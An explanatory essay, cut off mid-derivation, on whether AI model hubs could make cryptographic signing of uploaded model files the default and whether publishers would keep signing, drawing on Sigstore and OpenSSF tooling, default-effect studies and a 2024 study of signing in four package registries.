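# Opt-out signing of released AI model files: would publishers keep signing once they start?

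## What signing a model file involves

A model hub is a public website where people and companies publish trained AI models for others to download. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million. A published model is usually a folder containing the weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration files, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into units the model can process. Almost no models on public hubs have a digital signature, a small piece of data made with a secret key that lets anyone who downloads the folder check who released it and whether the files have changed since.

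A hub could sign every upload by default and let the publisher (the person or organisation that uploads the model) turn signing off. Evidence from ordinary software gives one reason to expect publishers to leave it on. A 2024 study of four registries, the public sites from which programmers download packages, found that maintainers who sign a package once tend to sign it again. Starting to sign may itself make people continue. Or the people who start may be those who would have signed every release anyway, in which case their record is a poor guide to what everyone else would do under a default.

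### Hashes, keys and signatures

Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits even for a hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so for most purposes comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

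A hash alone can't prove that a file is genuine. If a hub posts the hash next to the file, an intruder who can replace the file can replace the hash too. Many software projects record a package's hash when they first install it. This catches later changes, but as Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), it can't show whether the original bytes were correct.

A signature links a file's hash to the holder of a secret key. The publisher's computer generates this key, *sk*, along with a mathematically linked public key, *pk*. For a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the publisher computes σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)) and releases σ with the file. Anyone who has *pk* can hash the downloaded copy and run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ), which returns yes or no. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes for a file the publisher never signed, so a yes means that the holder of *sk* signed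 exactly these bytes.

A valid signature does not show whose key *pk* is. An impostor who opens an account under a famous company's name can generate a key pair and use it to sign files validly. The check is useful only to a user who already knows which key or identity to expect.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature indicates that a particular publisher released the files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not indicate whether the model is safe or good. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, excludes performance, fairness and robustness from what a signature guarantees. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not. Google assumes in its case for model signing that the training infrastructure is trustworthy; an intruder there can tamper with the weights before anyone signs them.

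Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test or the data used to train it. The signature shows who made the statement and stops others from editing it unnoticed. The statement may still be false, but users who discover this will know which publisher to distrust.

Another gap affects much of what people run. To fit a large model onto a laptop, someone, usually a third party, has to quantize it, or round its weights to fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of files in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None of the 198 they could score recorded the compiler and machine settings needed to repeat the conversion exactly, so users had no documented way to confirm that a quantized file came faithfully from the original. Liu and Tsai did recreate seven of eight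 files from four repositories, bit for bit, on ordinary x86 machines, after supplying two settings that the documentation omitted. A signature from the quantizer would not have shown that a file was faithful, since a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. A hub that signed all uploads by default would sign many such conversions, and those signatures would establish who made each conversion but not whether it was faithful.

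### Signing a folder of files

The standard way to sign a model comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) introduced the tool in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They complained that nothing on the public hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended in training. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) set out the file format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

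1. The tool goes through the folder and hashes every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces separately. It skips the bookkeeping files of git, the version-control program that many hubs use.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, the manifest: (path₁, h₁), (path₂, h₂), and so on.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same folder always yields the same text, and signs that text with the secret key.
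4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a user will need for checking them in one small file, called a bundle, which travels beside the model. The model files themselves stay as they were.
5. After downloading, the user runs the same tool in reverse. It checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again, and compares the results with the list. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

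Signing one list of a model's files, called a manifest, has advantages over signing each file separately. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that separate signatures would require users to fetch and check many of them, and would let the parts of a model get out of sync. With a manifest, an old tokenizer placed beside new weights fails the check even if the publisher once signed both. A user who needs only some of the files can still check just those.

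Any change to the signed files breaks the signature. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for checking the company's Granite models, tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified anything before they start. A publisher who corrects even a typo in a signed README file must sign again, so keeping a model signed takes more than one decision on release day.

Computing time is a weak objection to model signing, at least on the user's side. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads adds under 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass after the download adds up to 53%. The software is still at an early stage. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, still classed it as alpha, and IBM calls model signing an experimental feature.

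### Signing without a key to look after

A publisher with a long-lived secret key must protect it from theft, avoid losing it and give users the matching public key. If the secret key is stolen, the publisher must also persuade everyone to accept a replacement. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF backs, removes the need to manage a long-lived key. People call its method keyless signing, although it does use a key that exists for a few moments.

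The publisher types one command, and a browser page asks for a login with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login service returns a token that identifies who has just logged in. The signing tool generates a new key pair in the computer's memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the login identity, typically an email address. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The tool signs the manifest, discards the secret key, and enters the hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log whose entries can't be edited or deleted.

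The certificate expires after ten minutes, but the log entry carries a timestamp, so someone who downloads the model a year later can confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore, users rely on this entry instead of on the publisher to keep a key safe. Users still have to supply the identity they expect. The check command for a Granite model, for example, includes an IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service.

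The log can also reveal misuse. Someone who steals a publisher's login can obtain a genuine certificate and produce signatures that pass the check, but each signature leaves a public entry that the real owner can find. Sigstore's *Security model* makes the owner responsible for monitoring the log for unauthorised certificates, as the certificate authority does not do this. An academic who uploads two models a year is unlikely to check the log regularly.

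To sign a model file, a publisher runs one command and logs in once. An automated build service doesn't need to log in, because it presents its own identity. This makes default signing realistic, since a publisher who is uploading has already logged in to the hub, and the hub could run the remaining steps in the background. However, the public Sigstore service accepts only logins from providers on its list. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* (the manual for Red Hat's edition of the signing tool) lists Google, GitHub and Microsoft as the providers for individual developers. A hub that wanted to sign under its own account names would have to become a provider on Sigstore's list.

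### Whose signature it is

Hubs and registries can also sign files, but their signatures carry a different guarantee from a publisher's. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, signs each package's name, version and hash. This protects users from an attacker who controls a mirror or proxy (an intermediate server that passes on copies). It does not protect them from an intruder who has taken over npm's signing system, and it shows only that npm accepted the package, not who uploaded it.

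A signature that the publisher makes before uploading also lets users detect changes made by the hub, provided they check it themselves against the publisher's identity instead of relying on a badge on the hub's page. However, a hub, or someone who has broken into it, can delete the signature file. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that publisher signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is therefore too strong. When almost no models are signed, a missing signature alarms nobody. It becomes a warning only when users have learned to expect a signature from that publisher every time, so it matters whether publishers keep signing as well as whether they start.

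Default signing on a hub would probably produce something between a publisher signature and a registry signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. The result looks like a publisher signature, but the hub both confirms the identity and does the signing, so an intruder who controlled its login system could sign in anyone's name. The public log would record the forgery, whereas a registry signature that nobody logs would leave no such record. Signing at upload also gives an insider time to alter the weights after training, and the hub would then sign the altered version without detecting the change. For that reason, the Coalition for Secure AI wants publishers to sign as early as possible, and no later than when the model is stored on a hub.

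### Four rules for one upload command

When a registry signs everything in its own name, as npm does, publishers have no choice to make. If the signatures are in the publisher's name, publishers can choose whether to sign, and a hub can arrange that choice in four ways. Suppose publishers upload by typing `upload my-model`, an invented command.

| Rule | What `upload my-model` does | What else the publisher can do |
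|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Uploads the model unsigned | Add `--sign` to sign it |
| Opt-out | Signs the model and uploads it | Add `--no-sign` to leave it unsigned |
| Forced choice | Waits until the publisher answers yes or no to signing | Give either answer |
| Mandate | Fails unless the model carries a signature | Nothing, short of using another hub |

A default is what happens when the publisher chooses nothing. Opt-in and opt-out give publishers the same options for nearly the same effort, within a few keystrokes, and differ only in the default. If publishers had firm views about signing and acted on them, both rules would produce the same share of signed models, so any difference between the shares comes from the default. Forced choice has no default, so it is a useful baseline for what publishers pick when they have to pick something. A mandate can bring the share to 100%, but that share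 doesn't measure willingness, because unwilling publishers have either complied or left.

The default can be a setting on an account or on one computer instead of part of the upload command. To sign a commit (a recorded set of changes) in git, a person adds `-S` to the command each time. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* also gives a one-line setting, `commit.gpgsign true`, that makes git sign every commit on that computer. A person who enters that line has chosen to switch from opt-in to opt-out. A long run of signed commits afterwards would be weak evidence that people stick with defaults, since only people who wanted signing would have changed the setting.

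### What the hubs offer in late 2026

Hugging Face's documentation still describes how to sign commits but not model files. In July 2026 the security menu of its *Hub documentation* listed commit signing with GPG, an older key-based program, as the only signing feature, and the instructions were still there in September. Signing is opt-in and takes considerable setup. Publishers have to install GPG if their system lacks it, generate a key whose email address matches their Hugging Face account, paste the public half into a settings page, configure git, and then add the `-S` flag to each commit they want to sign. The site marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. An unsigned commit gets no mark, so nothing alerts visitors that the signature is missing.

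Checking these signatures outside the website has been awkward. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that git's own check gave different results from the website's badges because some publishers' public keys could not be found. The reply was that Hugging Face had no feature for publishing the keys and no date for adding one. As long as that is the case, users who rely on the badge have to trust Hugging Face, which a publisher's signature should make unnecessary.

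Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced trusted publishing on 8 June 2026. This feature lets an automated build service upload a model by proving its identity, without a stored password or token. It protects the upload, but the announcement mentions no signature that a downloader could check. Still, a hub that already verifies a build service's identity has part of what keyless signing needs. Hugging Face does use Sigstore's tools to sign the container images (packaged software environments) that it supplies through a joint service with Dell, according to its *Dell Enterprise Hub supply chain security*.

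Publishers can sign models on their own and upload the bundle as one more file. IBM does this for all Granite 4.0 checkpoints (released versions of the weights) on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*.

Most hubs provide either scanning or nothing in place of signatures. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. It scans uploads for malware and for dangerous code in pickle files, which can run programs when a user opens them, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find no issues. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on their file formats for safety, and PyTorch Hub offers no protection of its own. A scan looks for known kinds of harm inside a file but cannot establish who released it, so scans and signatures cannot replace each other.

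Two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Kaggle, have gone further. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. This policy covers only NVIDIA's own releases, so it sets no default for outside publishers. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that users still had to enforce signature checks manually when servers downloaded models. Kaggle's automatic signing comes closest to an opt-out rule for publishers in general, but OpenSSF describes it as an experiment and mentions no way for publishers to turn signing off.

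## Why people keep a default, and how long the effect lasts

Kaggle's experiment is almost the only evidence on default signing from model hubs. The rest has to come from other settings where someone set a default and counted who kept it, such as pension plans, health insurance, electricity tariffs and office heating. In most of these, people largely kept the default. Their reasons differed, and some wear off faster than others.

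### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, used the term status quo bias for people's tendency to keep what is already in place more often than their preferences would explain. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In the neutral version of one question, students chose among four investments for money they had inherited. Other students read that the money was already in one of the four and that taxes and fees on a move were insignificant, then decided whether to move it.

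An option gained support when the question presented it as the current state of affairs. Offered four car colours on equal terms, 22% of students picked red. When red was the status quo, 53% did, and when another colour was, 15%. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines. If *p* is the share of people who pick an option on neutral terms, then

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*p*

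share when something else is the status quo = 0.83*p*

The gap is 17 percentage points whatever *p* is. If 30% of publishers would choose signing when forced to choose, then under these equations about 42% would sign with an opt-out rule and 25% with an opt-in rule. Students answering a questionnaire in class are a poor basis for forecasting what publishers do. The figure is still useful because switching took the students no extra effort, so effort doesn't explain the 17-point gap.

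In the same study, students playing airline managers leased a fleet for one year and then chose again for the next, after the economic forecast had changed. In one version, 79% of one group and 86% of the other kept the fleet they had. Those rates alone don't establish inertia, because some students may have preferred large fleets, or small ones, in any economy. The proper test compares students who faced the same forecast with and without having made an earlier choice. Under a good forecast, 64% of first-time choosers took the large fleet, against 57% of those who had just been through a bad year, a difference well within chance. The earlier choice clearly mattered only in a later version, which offered four fleets in the second year (87% against 66%). For the same reason, a record of software maintainers who keep signing isn't enough to tell whether they continue out of inertia or because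 they would have chosen to sign anyway.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser then compared the real health plan choices of new and existing Harvard employees. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a given year. New employees had no plan to stick with, so their choices indicated what people wanted at the time. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 23% of new enrollees chose the old Blue Cross plan, while 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were still in it. The gap was similar at other ages. Existing employees would have had to switch plans about ten times as often for their choices to come close to those of new employees.

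Staying may have been partly sensible, because changing plan could mean changing doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 members moved to it within a year, about 5% of everyone enrolled in any plan. These people had seemed inert but were willing to make a small change.

A pension fund for university staff gave a less clear result. Once a year, members could change how they split future contributions between bonds and shares for free, but only 28% had ever done so. New members split their money much as old ones did, so the comparison could not show whether old members kept their split out of inertia or because they were content with it.

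### Effort, advice and loss

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) groups the reasons people keep a setting they didn't choose into three channels, called ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease refers to how much effort it takes to change the setting. That includes finding the right page, reading what the setting does, working out whether it matters, and clicking. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that if thinking a decision through takes a lot of effort, it can be rational to do it once and then keep the same choice.

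Endorsement means that people take a default as advice. A publisher who knows little about signing may assume that the hub's engineers switched it on for a good reason. This works only if the publisher trusts the hub. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, and another paper in which an opt-out default reduced take-up. If a hub presented signing as protection for downloaders but publishers suspected a commercial motive, the default could lose some of its effect.

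Endowment depends on what people take as their reference point. They tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so an option looks better once they see it as something they already have. Thaler and his co-authors begin *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias* with an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. When the wine would later fetch $200, he would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. A publisher sees signing as an extra chore under opt-in, but under opt-out, turning it off means giving up a signature and perhaps a "Verified" mark next to the model's name. If the hub shows no such mark, the publisher has little to lose, so this effect is probably weak.

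Economists disagree about how much of the status quo bias is due to loss aversion. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) treats inertia as a rival explanation, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in questions that didn't mention gains or losses.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each channel operated in 58 datasets on defaults. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but ease made no measurable difference. Effort may still matter, because the raters worked from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. In real institutions, the effort required varies a great deal. In Chile, people who did not want to donate their organs could once tick a box when renewing an identity card, but later had to produce a notarised statement.

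Samuelson and Zeckhauser also discuss commitment, which falls outside this scheme. People who have put time or money into a choice tend to justify it by repeating it. A maintainer who has generated keys, learned the commands and told users to check signatures has made such an investment, unlike a publisher whose hub signs everything in the background. So even if starting to sign does cause maintainers to continue, part of the effect may come from having chosen to sign, and a default would not reproduce that part.

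### How far a default moves people

The best-known field evidence comes from American workplace pensions called 401(k) plans. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that changed its enrollment rule in April 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up to join the plan. Afterwards, the company enrolled all new employees unless they refused, and by default put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money-market fund. By mid-1999, 86% of employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Most of the automatically enrolled participants also kept both the 3% rate and the money-market fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

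The two groups were not randomly assigned, but they joined the same company a year apart and were offered the same plan. It is therefore hard to attribute a gap of 37 points to differences between them. The gap is also about twice the one in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, as one would expect when changing the setting takes real effort and the subject is dull.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the research up to 2017, covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out rule raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with an opt-in rule, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. Defaults did not work measurably worse when the choice mainly helped others, which is mildly encouraging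 because signing mostly benefits the people who download a model.

Results may look this good partly because failed experiments go unpublished. The debate over this has been about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or incentives. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many unfavourable results went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also arrived at roughly zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

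The findings for defaults are less negative than those titles suggest. Maier and colleagues put defaults in a category called "structure", where the corrected average effect was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. That is weak support, and it covers other changes to the structure of a choice as well as defaults.

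Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that one average for hundreds of unlike interventions means little. It estimates that the positive effects still average 0.37 after correction. The objection is fair, but the 0.37 doesn't show how well nudges work overall, because an average of only the positive effects would be positive even if half of all nudges backfired. It is a reason to believe that some nudges work, but a hub would still have to find out whether its own default does.

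In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided publication bias by getting the results of every trial, published or not, from two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. Nudges in academic journals raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the units' trials by 1.4. In the final version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. The units mostly sent letters and emails, and the main analysis left out the one trial that changed a default, so the 1.4 points can't be the true size of a default effect, though readers sometimes take it that way. DellaVigna and Linos expect defaults to have larger effects, but they rely on Jachimowicz and colleagues for this.

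Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing results in their set of studies, and the test suggested, oddly, that studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that such tests are unreliable when effects vary this much. Other findings on defaults are mixed. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average effect at 0.58, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00, but from only 14 effects. *Framing the Default* found weak or no effects when people made hypothetical decisions about a job and taking medicine.

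Some of the variation depends on how much time people have and what they already want. In experiments by White and colleagues (*The Limits of Defaults*, 2021), defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. These findings suggest that a signing default would influence a publisher who is hurrying to release a model and has nothing against signing, but would have much less effect on a company whose lawyers and security staff will discuss the setting for a month.

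### What happens after the first choice

A signing default is of limited use if it produces only one signed upload. Jachimowicz and colleagues coded their studies for subject, country, decade and several other features, but not for how much time had passed since the default was introduced, so their average provides little evidence about whether publishers would still be signing in the third year.

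Pension records do cover later years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) followed employees at three large firms that had introduced automatic enrolment. At first about 80% of participants kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. After three years about half still did. If the rate of change was steady, about 15% of those who still had both defaults gave up at least one each year. Few of them left the plan altogether, so participation lasted longer than the default settings did.

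Even so, the long-run gain in savings is smaller than early results suggested. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine 401(k) plans and accounted for what earlier studies had left out: employees change jobs, often before they have earned the full right to their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. A default that also raised the contribution rate each year added only about 0.3%, mainly because people opted out of the increases. Only 40% accepted the first one, and more dropped out later.

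Publishers change jobs too, and a default attached to a hub account ends when a researcher opens a new account at the next university or a laboratory moves its releases to another hub. The refusals of the yearly increase also suggest that if a hub began with simple signing and later added requirements, such as a signed statement about training data, each addition might give publishers a new reason to revisit the setting.

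*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) comes closest to testing whether a default can start a habit. At a mobile phone company in Afghanistan, a random half of the employees in the study had 5% of their salary paid into a savings account unless they opted out, and the other half had to opt in. The default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as topping up the employees' savings by half. Employees who had started out enrolled were also more likely to make an active decision to save after the study ended. Selection can't explain this difference because enrollment was assigned at random, and an unchanged setting can't explain it because the later decision was an active one. Something about having saved made people want to save, and the default also changed their attitudes to saving.

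This is the most hopeful result for opt-out signing, but it probably applies only in part. Savers see their balance grow, whereas publishers who sign their models see no comparable return unless downloaders check the signatures, and hardly any currently do.

The longest-lasting default effect here comes from green electricity. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors*, used records from Swiss suppliers that had made renewable power the standard tariff. About 80% of customers, businesses as well as households, stayed with it, and the effect lasted for at least four years. The business result is relevant because many model publishers are companies, and one might have expected cost-conscious organisations to be harder to steer. However, one success is weak evidence about behavioural interventions in general.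 Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reach the conclusion in their title after correcting for publication bias across many kinds of intervention.

Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) found a different result for office heating. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, they randomly lowered the default temperature in offices over six weeks of winter. For each degree they lowered the default, the temperature people chose fell by 0.38 degrees on average. A one-degree cut lowered the chosen settings more than a two-degree cut did, because people who felt cold turned the heating up. People who had often adjusted their thermostat before the experiment also responded less to the default.

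People notice the thermostat setting more often than the tariff. Electricity from a wind farm works like any other, so a customer can go months without being reminded of the tariff, whereas people in a cold room notice the temperature every hour. Signing would resemble the tariff if it ran in the background after a login that the publisher needs anyway. It would be closer to the thermostat if it opened a browser page at each upload, or failed when someone corrected a README.

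### A security default for logins

Microsoft has run a security default on a large scale since October 2019, when it began switching on settings called security defaults for new organisations that use its cloud login service. Staff must register a second proof of identity besides their password, usually a phone app. An administrator can turn the settings off. In 2022 Microsoft began extending them to older organisations, whose administrators could refuse the change or postpone it for up to 14 days.

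Alex Weinert of Microsoft announced the extension in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022). He wrote that most customers leave the settings on, but gave no percentage. He reported 80% fewer compromised accounts in these organisations than among Microsoft's customers overall, but Microsoft did not assign the settings at random, and newer organisations may differ in other ways.

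Even an exact share would be hard to interpret, because organisations that want stricter or more detailed login rules have to turn security defaults off before they can use Microsoft's more advanced system. Some of those that opted out were therefore more secure than those that stayed. A hub would have the same problem if a company turned off automatic signing because it already signed its models in its own build service. Before counting opt-outs as refusals to sign, the hub would have to check whether those publishers' models carried another signature.

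A second login step is in one respect harder to keep than signing, because it repeatedly interrupts staff, while signing can run in the background without interrupting anyone. But organisations have more reason to put up with the login step, because a stolen account hurts the organisation that owns it, while most of the risk from an unsigned model falls on people outside the publisher.

### When a publisher would opt out

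Simple arithmetic shows which publishers a default is likely to hold. Let *K* be the one-time cost of changing the setting, *n* the number of models a publisher still expects to upload, and *c* the net nuisance of signing each one, meaning the trouble it causes minus whatever the publisher gains from it. A publisher who adds these up correctly opts out when

*n* × *c* > *K*

Suppose it takes ten minutes to find the setting, read about it and change it, and signing adds a net minute to each upload. Turning signing off then saves time only for publishers who expect to make more than ten uploads. A doctoral student who expects to release two more models would spend ten minutes to save two, and so leaves signing on. A volunteer who converts other people's models to run on laptops and expects to upload 200 of them would save 200 minutes, and so turns it off.

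Likewise, under an opt-in rule, a publisher who gains from signing turns it on only if the total gain exceeds *K*. Publishers whose total gain or loss is smaller than *K* keep whichever default they are given. With four uploads to go, this group includes anyone for whom signing is worth between minus 2.5 and plus 2.5 minutes per upload. With 200 to go, the range shrinks to three seconds either way. The default therefore mainly affects publishers who upload rarely. The thermostat experiment fits this, since the people who were used to adjusting the heating were the hardest to influence.

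A hub could therefore report that most publishers sign even though most of its new models are unsigned. Suppose 900 publishers each upload two models and 100 each upload 50. Under the same assumptions as before, the 900 leave signing on and the 100 turn it off. Then 90% of publishers sign, but only 1,800 of 6,800 models, or 26%, are signed.

The rule also implies that a publisher who finds it worthwhile to opt out should do so at the start, because the number of uploads still to come only falls. Someone who opts out in the third year has probably learned something, for instance that signing is more trouble than it seemed or that many more releases are coming.

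Procrastination can keep people on a default even when switching would save them time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, analysed people who give extra weight to whatever is immediate and wrongly expect to be more patient next time. Suppose the volunteer with 200 uploads counts a minute today in full but any later minute as only 0.7 of a minute. Changing the setting today takes ten minutes. Putting it off until the next upload counts as only eight, one for the nuisance now and seven (0.7 × 10) for the change later. So the volunteer puts it off, intending to do it next time, but at the next upload the calculation is the same. The volunteer can lose 200 minutes this way to avoid a ten-minute change.

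If β is the weight such a person gives to later minutes, they keep postponing as long as *c* is less than (1 − β) × *K*. In this example, that limit is three minutes per upload. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani concluded that this kind of impatience and the mental effort of comparing savings plans together explained most of the default effect in Afghanistan.

Procrastination would thus keep many frequent uploaders signing who would be better off opting out. That raises the signing rate but makes it a poor measure of consent. The remedy is to make the setting easy to change. If opting out took three minutes instead of ten, the volunteer would be weighing three minutes today against the equivalent of 3.1 minutes for waiting, and would opt out today. Because of procrastination, today's low signing rates also aren't evidence that publishers object to signing. Someone who would happily sign, but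 has to spend an hour setting up keys first, can postpone that hour for years.

If publishers keep signing only because they put off changing the setting, a single failure can make them stop. Suppose signing normally takes a minute, but one evening it fails and delays a release by half an hour. That delay is longer than the ten minutes it takes to turn signing off, so even a habitual procrastinator will do it on the spot. If the change applies to the whole account and not just to that upload, every later model goes out unsigned until the publisher turns signing back on. That takes another ten minutes, which are just as easy to postpone.

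## Do software maintainers keep signing once they start?

The claim that maintainers who sign a package once tend to sign it again comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* by Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024). To find out what makes people sign, they compared registries with different rules and tools. They treated the differences as a rough substitute for an experiment, since nobody can assign maintainers to registries at random.

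### Four registries over nine years

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, let maintainers attach PGP signatures until May 2023. Maven Central, its counterpart for Java, has required signatures since 2005. Docker Hub, which distributes container images, has a signing tool built into the `docker` command. Hugging Face supports signed commits but had no stated policy on signing.

To see change over time, Schorlemmer and colleagues kept only packages with at least five versions between January 2015 and December 2023. They counted tags, the labels that mark versions of an image, as versions on Docker Hub, and commits as versions on Hugging Face. The filter removed about two-thirds of PyPI's packages and nine-tenths of Docker Hub's. It therefore left out most of the people who upload rarely, who are the publishers most likely to keep a default.

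One of the study's four hypotheses was that the first signature is the hardest, and that once someone has set up a package for signing, its later versions will have signatures too. The reasoning was that signing is difficult to learn, but a maintainer has to learn it only once. The other three hypotheses concerned registry policy, signing tools, and events such as cyberattacks.

To test this hypothesis, Schorlemmer and colleagues calculated the share of all artifacts that were signed, then the share among artifacts whose package already had a signature on an earlier one. An artifact is anything a maintainer can sign separately: a file on PyPI or Maven Central, a tag on Docker Hub, or a commit on Hugging Face.

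| Registry | Share of all artifacts with a signature | Share when an earlier artifact in the package had one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 1.25% | 42.60% | 34 |
| Maven Central | 94.14% | 96.00% | 1.02 |
| Docker Hub | 2.47% | 88.30% | 36 |
| Hugging Face | 0.07% | 15.10% | 216 |

The paper includes no significance test for these figures, but with millions of artifacts, chance is less of a concern than other sources of error. It describes the increase outside Maven Central as about forty-fold, which is roughly right for PyPI and Docker Hub but far too low for Hugging Face.

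Hugging Face has the largest ratio in the table, 216, but also the lowest persistence. The ratio is large because almost nobody signs there to begin with. Even after a signed commit, only about 15% of later commits in the same repository are signed. A hub that wants lasting compliance should look at that 15% and ignore the ratio. Maven Central's ratio is equally uninformative, since with 94% of artifacts signed it could never exceed 1.06.

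Schorlemmer and colleagues write in their list of contributions that starting to sign correlates with continuing. In their results, they also suggest that getting past the first signature encourages later ones, but the table supports only the correlation.

### What counts as signing again

The table's second column of percentages covers every artifact whose package had an earlier signed artifact. If a package had one signed file in 2015 and none since, all its later files count as failures to sign. The chance that a PyPI maintainer who signed the last release will sign the next one could therefore be much higher than 42.60%. PyPI's figure also includes seven months when maintainers could no longer easily add signatures.

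Counting files instead of releases pushes the figures up. A PyPI version has two files on average and a Maven version about four, and a maintainer who signs a release presumably signs all its files together. If a package has five releases of two files each and its maintainer signs only the first release, nine files follow the first signed file and one of them is signed. The package scores 11% even though the maintainer never signed a second release.

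Packages with many artifacts also count for more. Suppose an automated publisher on Docker Hub signs all of its 10,000 tags, while 100 other publishers each sign one tag and then add ten unsigned ones. Persistence would be 9,999 of 10,999 later tags, or 91%, even though 100 of the 101 publishers stopped after their first signed tag. Docker Hub packages in the study had about 100 tags on average, and a few with far more could largely determine the 88.30% figure.

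The table includes every signature, valid or not. Only about half of the signatures on PyPI and a fifth of those on Hugging Face passed verification, so some of the people who kept signing were repeating a mistake.

### Selection alone could produce these figures

Imagine a registry where nobody's behaviour ever changes. A share *s* of packages belongs to signers, who sign each artifact with a fixed probability *q*, and the remaining packages never sign anything. All packages have the same number of artifacts. Then

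share of all artifacts with a signature = *s* × *q*

share when an earlier artifact had one = *q*

The second line holds because only signers' packages ever have an earlier signature, and signers sign the next artifact with probability *q* whatever they did before. Dividing the first line by the second gives *s*. Signers would have 2.9% of packages on PyPI (1.25 / 42.60), 2.8% on Docker Hub and about 0.5% on Hugging Face. On Maven Central, they would have 98% of packages and sign 96% of the time. This imaginary registry reproduces the whole table without any inertia.

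The result doesn't depend on having only two types. If each package has its own fixed probability *p* of signing, then the chance of a signature, given one on the artifact just before, is

mean of *p* + (variance of *p*) / (mean of *p*)

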